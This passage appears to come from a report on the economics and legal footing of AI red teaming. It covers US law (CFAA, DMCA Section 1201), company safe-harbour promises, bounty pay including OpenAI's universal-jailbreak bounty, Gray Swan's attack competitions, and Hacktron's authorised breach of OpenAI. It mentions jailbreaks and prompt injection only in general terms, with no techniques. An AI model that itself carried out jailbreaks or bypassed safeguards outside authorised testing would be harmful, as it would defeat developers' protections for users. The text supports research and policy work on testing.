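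The policy does not affect civil lawsuits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It also does not remove the risk from state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one, according to EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022). EFF, a digital rights group, wants Congress or the courts to narrow the CFAA itself. The Justice Department replaced its 2014 policy with this one without a vote in Congress, and could replace this one the same way.

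### The request for a copyright exemption

Copyright law matters because AI systems contain software, which copyright protects. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on a film. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already have one.

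AI researchers asked for their own exemption from Section 1201 in the round that ended in October 2024. They wanted to study harmful or undesirable answers from AI models, including those that are biased, sexually explicit or infringe copyright. Opponents argued that the request was too broad and premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported an exemption. It thought most of the research fell outside Section 1201 but that using certain prompts might violate it, and it believed academics who said the law discouraged their research.

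According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the Librarian refused the exemption from Section 1201 because it wouldn't remove the researchers' difficulties, which came from companies' control of their own platforms. For example, copyright law isn't involved if Midjourney closes a researcher's account under its terms of use.

This defeat also helped the researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office stated that some common methods don't violate Section 1201 by themselves. These include prompt injection, jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around rate limits. Advocates who had asked for this clarification wrote the article, so they had a reason to present the result as a success. Still, a researcher who receives a legal threat under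 Section 1201 can cite the Copyright Office's reasoning.

The researchers still didn't get an exemption. Breaking encryption to study bias may violate Section 1201, even though the existing exemption may cover doing the same to study security. Opening a new account after a ban may also breach the company's terms or, in some circumstances, violate the CFAA.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun another round and grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first comments, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. That overview doesn't list the classes, so AI researchers who want to comment will need to check the full notice to see whether any covers their work. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

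### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Each company can promise not to use its own rights against researchers who act in good faith, without waiting for Congress or the Copyright Office. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some offered a promise of this kind, called a safe harbour. But the promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as getting into another person's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reassuring.

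Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments. In the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their tests as authorised under the CFAA, make no claims under the DMCA and waive any terms of use that forbade the research. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and usually keep the details secret for an agreed period, often 90 days.

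Under the technical commitment, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had closed by mistake. This is harder to carry out, because a criminal and a researcher can send the same prompt. The team suggested that universities or non-profit groups could approve researchers in advance, with each organisation responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. A company that didn't want to share the decision about whom to approve could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

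Community-run networks could also approve researchers. AI Village would take a big risk by vouching for everyone on its server, but it could approve a smaller group, perhaps people who had given talks or reported flaws before. BT6 would have to persuade a developer to trust people who use pseudonyms. Either network would also need volunteers to check applications, and would probably anger some of the people it turned down.

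After OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal, it widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The team called this a partial improvement because OpenAI's wording left some doubt about which activities the safe harbour covered. The paper doesn't report any company adopting both commitments in full.

The proposal would protect researchers only from the company that made the promise. It couldn't prevent criminal charges, for instance against someone who deliberately got an image generator to produce illegal pictures. The team wanted governments to provide guidance or legal protection for that kind of testing.

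### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne gave its customers a standard promise they could adopt, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

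According to HackerOne's guide to the framework, a company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted practice. The company also can't withdraw protection from a test after the fact. These limits fix the weakness in the older promises by Meta and Anthropic, at least in principle. But the guide doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute, so a researcher and a company that still disagree could end up in court.

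HackerOne applies its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, to every new programme by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their HackerOne page, so Dana can check for it before she starts testing. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products or flaws a programme accepts, so a company could promise Dana legal protection and still reject her report.

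HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic and several other well-known organisations as customers, but it doesn't identify any that have adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in making its platform look safe for researchers, but that doesn't make the promise less useful to them if companies sign up.

| Protection | What does it protect? | Who has adopted it? | What does it leave exposed? |
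|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's 2022 policy | Good-faith security research, from federal charges under the CFAA | The Justice Department, for all federal prosecutors | Civil lawsuits, state charges, and perhaps AI research outside security |
| Copyright Office's 2024 reasoning | Common methods such as jailbreak prompts, from claims under Section 1201 | The Copyright Office, without granting an exemption | Breaking encryption for research outside security; claims under other laws |
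| 2024 safe harbour proposal | Good-faith AI research, from a company's lawsuits and account bans | OpenAI, in part | Criminal charges, and claims by anyone else |
| HackerOne's 2026 framework | Good-faith AI research, from an adopting company's lawsuits and some of its terms | No adopters named in the announcement | Criminal charges, and tests of other companies' systems |

The first two protections are part of American law or policy. A researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw who tests an American company's model also has to follow local law, which may be stricter.

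If Alder adopts HackerOne's framework, Dana gets a promise about Alder's assistant but not about Birch's or Cedar's. She would be safest if she read those two companies' rules before trying her line on their assistants, and wrote to either company if its rules were unclear. That could take weeks, and the companies might not reply. But Alder may want to know quickly whether its competitors have the same flaw, because that would affect how long everyone has to keep it secret.

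## Who is paid, who profits, and can the researchers stay independent?

Even if a company promises not to sue Dana, she may not be paid for her time. Alder might pay her a bounty, but Cedar closed her report, so she would probably earn nothing for her work on Cedar's assistant. Under an hourly contract, she would have earned the same whatever she found.

### Who bears the risk of finding nothing?

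Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, earned $10,000 in almost a year on Gray Swan's Arena, according to Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5*. He entered more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged less than $10 each. That is under $20 an hour if a typical challenge took him half an hour, or under $5 if it took two hours. Bettridge began because he enjoyed seeing models fail, and he had a salary. Someone who needed the money for rent couldn't rely on prizes, because Gray Swan knows what it will pay out before a challenge starts, but entrants don't know whether they will get any of it.

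Trajectory Labs has advertised a two-month red teaming contract at $50 to $80 an hour. Someone working 40 hours a week would earn roughly $17,000 to $28,000, even if they found no flaws. They would then have to look for more work, and might not get another contract if the first had produced no results.

| Form of pay | Example | Who bears the risk of finding nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer work | Running AI Village's journal clubs and workshops | The volunteer, who earns nothing either way |
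| Prizes | Bettridge's $10,000 | The entrant |
| Bounties | Up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in OpenAI's main products | The researcher |
| Hourly contracts | $50–$80 an hour at Trajectory Labs | The company, until the contract ends |
| Stipends | $3,850 a week for Anthropic's security fellows in the US | Mostly the funder |
| Unrestricted gifts | $25,000 from Microsoft to a university laboratory | The funder |

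A fellow with a stipend is still paid if four months of work produce no result, but may find it harder to get the next job. A laboratory with an unrestricted gift can even change its research subject. Grant applicants take a risk earlier, when they write the proposal. By March 2025, OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme had funded 28 research projects from more than 1,000 applications. If each application took ten hours, the unsuccessful applicants did more than 9,700 hours of unpaid work.

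### OpenAI's larger bounties

OpenAI raised its security bounties on 2 November 2026. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or OpenAI's API for developers can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000 before bonuses, a limit unchanged since March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000. The main changes are larger rewards for less exceptional flaws and bonuses for all flaws.

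The bonuses multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. OpenAI's example of the largest possible reward is $171,925, so the multiplier for the highest of its five loyalty tiers must also be 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers turn $30,000 into about $51,577. That is OpenAI's example for a flaw that lets an attacker take over someone's ChatGPT account with one click, which would previously have earned $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Centrum.cz (2026) points out that these are illustrations, not real incidents. If newcomers get no loyalty bonus, one who sent in the same excellent report would receive $44,850, which is about $6,700 less, a difference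 slightly larger than the entire old reward.

The new rewards make bounty hunting much more competitive with contract work. Someone who spends 200 hours looking for a flaw could have earned $10,000 contracting at $50 an hour. At the old reward of $6,500, they would have earned less than that even if success were certain. At $51,577, they need only about a 19% chance of success to earn as much on average. The researcher still bears the risk, though, because a 19% chance means earning nothing about four times in five.

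OpenAI also decides how serious a flaw is, and its past rewards seem low by the new standard. Parameter Labs received $5,000 for finding a way to read people's private chats, according to Punto Informatico. OpenAI's example of a flaw that would earn the top reward, $171,925, is one that exposes other people's conversations. The two flaws may differ in how easily an attacker could use them, but OpenAI would probably pay much more for Parameter Labs' discovery now. OpenAI will top up a past reward to the new scale only if it paid that reward in the 30 days before the announcement.

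Researchers can earn less for reporting safety problems than for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for a serious problem if the reporter can reproduce it consistently and suggests a fix. SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI sets the amounts at its discretion. Someone who could look for either kind of flaw would therefore have a financial reason to choose security.

Biology is an exception. OpenAI's private bounty on biological risks offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden questions. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, again at its discretion. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the $50,000 is partly payment for confidentiality, and those who find nothing are bound by the agreement without being paid.

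### What Gray Swan gets from its contributors

About 15,000 people use Gray Swan's Arena. The competitions aren't the company's main product, but it uses the users' attempts to train two products it sells. Shade is an AI agent that continuously attacks a customer's system to look for flaws. Cygnal is software that screens what goes into and comes out of a model and blocks harmful answers. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of the Forbes story, presents this human data as Gray Swan's advantage over its competitors.

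Gray Swan signed its first client, OpenAI, less than a month after launching. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance followed. AI developers still provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, though it also has 20 large business clients. In 2026, it raised $40 million from investors at a valuation of $200 million.

Dividing that valuation by the number of Arena users gives about $13,300 each. This is more than Bettridge earned, but it greatly overstates the value of a typical user's attempts, because investors were also paying for software, employees, contracts and expected growth. Many of the 15,000 users may have tried a challenge once and left. Each entrant also has little bargaining power, even if the whole collection of attacks is very valuable to Gray Swan, because someone else will probably find a similar attack.

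Entrants grant Gray Swan an irrevocable licence but still own their attacks, so they can presumably reuse them once the company allows discussion. But they can't withdraw an attack from Shade's training data or claim a share when Gray Swan sells Shade to a bank.

Customers have somewhat more control. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), a general agreement for customers of its AI services, says that they own what they type and the answers they receive. Gray Swan may use both to improve its services unless the two sides agree otherwise. A bank with a large contract could ask for that exception, but a student entering a competition would probably have to accept the standard rules. Customers who suggest an improvement give Gray Swan all rights to the idea without payment.

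Arena users also get benefits such as practice and results they can show employers. Bettridge came to see testing as important because powerful models are available to anyone. But contributors are also helping to automate their own work. If Shade learns to find most of the flaws that people now find in competitions, Gray Swan will have less reason to pay people to find them. It will still need people who can invent attacks that Shade has not learned, which is harder than what many entrants do now.

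Gray Swan could make the exchange fairer without paying much more. Before each challenge, it could say which products it expects to train on the results. It could also give entrants a copy of everything they submitted and pay an extra bonus for an attack that proves especially useful later.

### Zico Kolter's two roles

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan with his colleague Matt Fredrikson and is its chief scientist. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. According to the foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) suggests in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter may have one of the most important jobs in the technology industry.

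Kolter therefore oversees safety at OpenAI, which buys safety testing from his own company, Gray Swan. OpenAI's staff might hesitate to drop Gray Swan or complain about its work, and Gray Swan might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses OpenAI. Gray Swan also tests models for OpenAI's competitors, sometimes before release, so they have to trust that nothing they show it will reach an OpenAI director.

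His expertise is also a good reason to have him on the committee. In 2023, he and Fredrikson helped find a way past the safeguards on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so he knows how such safeguards fail. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he told The Bradford Era (2024) when he joined the board. OpenAI could find directors with no ties to the security industry, but they might be less able to tell when its staff were wrong.

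When OpenAI appointed Kolter, it disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and Datadog's conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists both roles. Disclosure lets other people watch for favouritism, but it doesn't stop Kolter from voting on something that affects his company. Neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan appears to have published a rule on whether he must leave the discussion when the committee considers Gray Swan's work, or to have said whether he has sold any shares. They may have private rules that deal with this.

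OpenAI has changed the committee before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest (Fortune, 2024), and Kolter became chair. Altman's conflict was more direct because he would have been overseeing his own decisions. For Kolter, it might be enough to have another member decide anything that involves Gray Swan, and to publish how much OpenAI pays the company each year.

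There is no public evidence that Kolter has favoured Gray Swan or that Gray Swan has been lenient with OpenAI. OpenAI's competitors continue to use Gray Swan, which suggests that they aren't very worried about leaks, though they may also have few other suppliers.

### Hacktron's move from bounties to partnership

Researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, broke into OpenAI's systems on 25 July 2026 under the rules of OpenAI's bounty programme. They reached employees' accounts and OpenAI's private code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. They say they then stopped and reported the flaws without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

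Hacktron published its account in mid-September, about eight weeks after the break-in. Its press page, *メディア*, lists dozens of news stories about the attack, many with headlines unflattering to OpenAI. It also lists October podcasts in which Hacktron's researchers discussed the attack. The bounty programme clearly didn't stop them from embarrassing OpenAI, which had paid them.

OpenAI later made Hacktron a partner. Hacktron's researchers now work with OpenAI's engineers on the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, and have broader access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, presents the partnership as a continuation of the company's bounty work and praises OpenAI for "setting a strong example". He doesn't mention the fee or whether Hacktron may publish what it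 finds.

Gavin Kliger, who runs another new partner, Cathedral Systems, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Executives routinely praise new clients, so the two statements are poor evidence that either firm will play down a flaw. They do show that readers shouldn't treat a partner's praise as an independent opinion.

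Hacktron also has other ways to earn money. Hacktron's *チーム*, a page of staff biographies, reports that a Hacktron team earned $170,000 from Vercel, a web hosting company. One of Hacktron's founders has received $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple. Past rewards don't guarantee future income, but people who can earn that much elsewhere don't need another $6,500 from OpenAI.

Access may be harder to replace than money. Hacktron found the July flaws with the help of a less restricted version of Claude Opus 5 for approved researchers. If OpenAI withdrew its models, Hacktron could perhaps go back to Anthropic's. A researcher approved by only one developer would have more to lose by annoying it.

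Some firms now also earn money from their access. OpenAI lets 16 approved companies, including IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike, use its security models for clients who don't get the models themselves (Help Net Security, *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, 2026). A firm that sold $5 million of this work a year would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if OpenAI never paid it anything.

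### How pay and access could soften criticism

Bounties can encourage researchers to be frank with a company in private but say less in public. Bounty hunters earn more for reporting worse flaws, so they have a reason to be blunt with the company, or even to exaggerate. Once paid, they gain little by telling the public, and they may want the company to treat their next report generously. OpenAI's loyalty bonus could further discourage its most experienced bounty hunters from criticizing it publicly.

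Hopes of a job could have a similar effect. Anthropic hires many of its past fellows, so a current fellow might avoid criticising the company. Clint Gibler, who writes tl;dr sec, a newsletter many security researchers read, has joined OpenAI to lead its cybersecurity work. He announced the move in *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, so readers can take it into account when he writes about OpenAI. The move doesn't show that he softened anything he wrote beforehand.

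Companies can also end up with friendly testers without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a developer works with ten outsiders, and four criticise it publicly. If it invites back only the other six, none of its remaining testers will have criticised it publicly, though each may be sincere. This would be hard to detect from outside, because a company can have many good reasons not to invite someone again.

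Some evidence suggests that outsiders can resist these pressures. Hacktron published its findings after taking OpenAI's money, and BT6 turned down Anthropic's closed challenge because it wanted open data. But both groups have strong reputations, so their choices don't show how a newcomer who has found one flaw and badly wants a job would act.

A direct test would compare how harshly researchers judge companies that pay them and companies that don't. An organiser could collect 100 reports, remove the names of the companies and researchers, and ask independent experts to rate how serious each flaw is. If researchers consistently rated flaws as less serious than the experts did, but only for companies that pay them, that would be good evidence of influence. The test would miss flaws that researchers never wrote down. Gray Swan reduces this problem in competitions where entrants don't know which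 model they are attacking, so they can't favour a company they hope will hire them.

Contracts can protect researchers who want to publish. They could, for example, let a tester publish 90 days after reporting a flaw and let the company remove only details that would help an attacker. The right to publish should also cover unfavourable conclusions, such as that the company released a product too early. But the company could still choose not to rehire the tester, so this right is most useful to people who can find other work.

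Having several funders also helps. A consultancy that gets 20% of its income from OpenAI can afford to lose OpenAI more easily than one that gets 80%. Having several funders helps less when the criticism applies to the whole industry. A firm paid by six AI developers might be willing to criticise any one of them but hesitate to argue that all six should delay their next models.

Microsoft's gifts to university laboratories don't require any results in return, which removes most of the pressure to reach a particular one. A professor may still want to please Microsoft in the hope of another gift next year. Microsoft could reduce that pressure by committing several years of money in advance, or by letting an independent foundation choose who gets it. But at $25,000, each gift is probably too small to lead a well-funded laboratory to change its conclusions.

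### Resource or participant?

Unpaid work can still be worthwhile if people learn from it or believe in it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, questions whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The researchers interviewed 26 people and took part in three public red teaming events as observers. They found that such events teach people how AI models fail, but let them judge only systems that companies have already built. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't build a companion chatbot for children can show that it gives bad answers, but has no say in whether the company makes it.

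The Arena treats its users partly as a resource, since their attempts go into products they don't own, but they take part willingly and can stop at any time. Interviews with 26 people can show how those people understand this kind of work, but not what share of 15,000 competitors feel they get a fair deal.

Testers also have to read what they get a model to write. At the 3.4% success rate in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 34 times. Much of the resulting text would be harmless to read, such as an invented customer's address. But a tester who specialises in prompts about self-harm or sexual violence may read distressing material every day, and a more skilled tester will see more of it.

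The form of pay can make this strain worse. A competitor who needs one more success to win a prize has a reason to keep working late at night. An hourly contract can include breaks, counselling and a limit on time spent with the worst material, if the employer agrees. Community members can talk to one another about what they have read, but an NDA may stop someone from telling a friend what upset them.

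A platform could survey its testers before they begin and every few months afterward to learn how they are coping. The survey would have to include people who have stopped testing, because those who found the work most upsetting may leave first.

### What outsiders cost the companies

The bounty itself may be a small part of what a company spends, because staff also have to read every report, including bad ones generated with AI. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounties in January 2026 because it received so many unreliable reports, according to Clubic. Google has also temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek, though its reason may be different.

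If one report in twenty is real, as the log4j maintainers estimated, and each report takes half an hour to check, staff spend ten hours for every real flaw, which would cost a company $1,000 at $100 an hour. OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws in the three years to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. At the same rate, it would have spent about 4,100 hours on checking, less than one full-time job over that period. A complicated report may take days to check, but a large AI developer can afford this work much more easily than a small open-source project can.

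OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for a high-quality report, which shifts some of the work to researchers. For a $30,000 flaw, that is $4,500 before any other bonuses. In return, OpenAI's engineers get a reliable demonstration that shows when an attacker could use the flaw and what damage they could do.

Rejecting reports too quickly can also do harm. In *URGENT*, the independent researcher Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him what appeared to be other people's private data, including health information. By his account, the people who sorted the reports failed to recognise the problem at first, but later reopened his case, gave it the highest priority and paid him $2,000. A chatbot can invent a medical record that looks real, so staff have to find out whether the person exists before they know if there has been a leak. If they wrongly assume that the model made up the record,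 the leak continues.

Engineers then have to fix the real flaws. OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and repair security weaknesses, according to TechRadar. At a company with 1,000 developers, one week from a quarter of them would be 250 weeks of work, or about five years for one person. Much of this work would be necessary even without outsiders, so a company shouldn't attribute all of it to the bounty programme.

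Companies also risk exposing unreleased products. A tester may learn what a new model can do and when it will launch, which could help a competitor. Even work on released products can reveal secrets, as when Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code. OpenAI could check its records to see what the researchers had opened, but the researchers would still know what they had read.

OpenAI's 30% bonus for flaws in recent features avoids part of this risk. It encourages outsiders to test a feature as soon as it launches, without giving them early access. However, customers are already using the feature while the researchers look for flaws.
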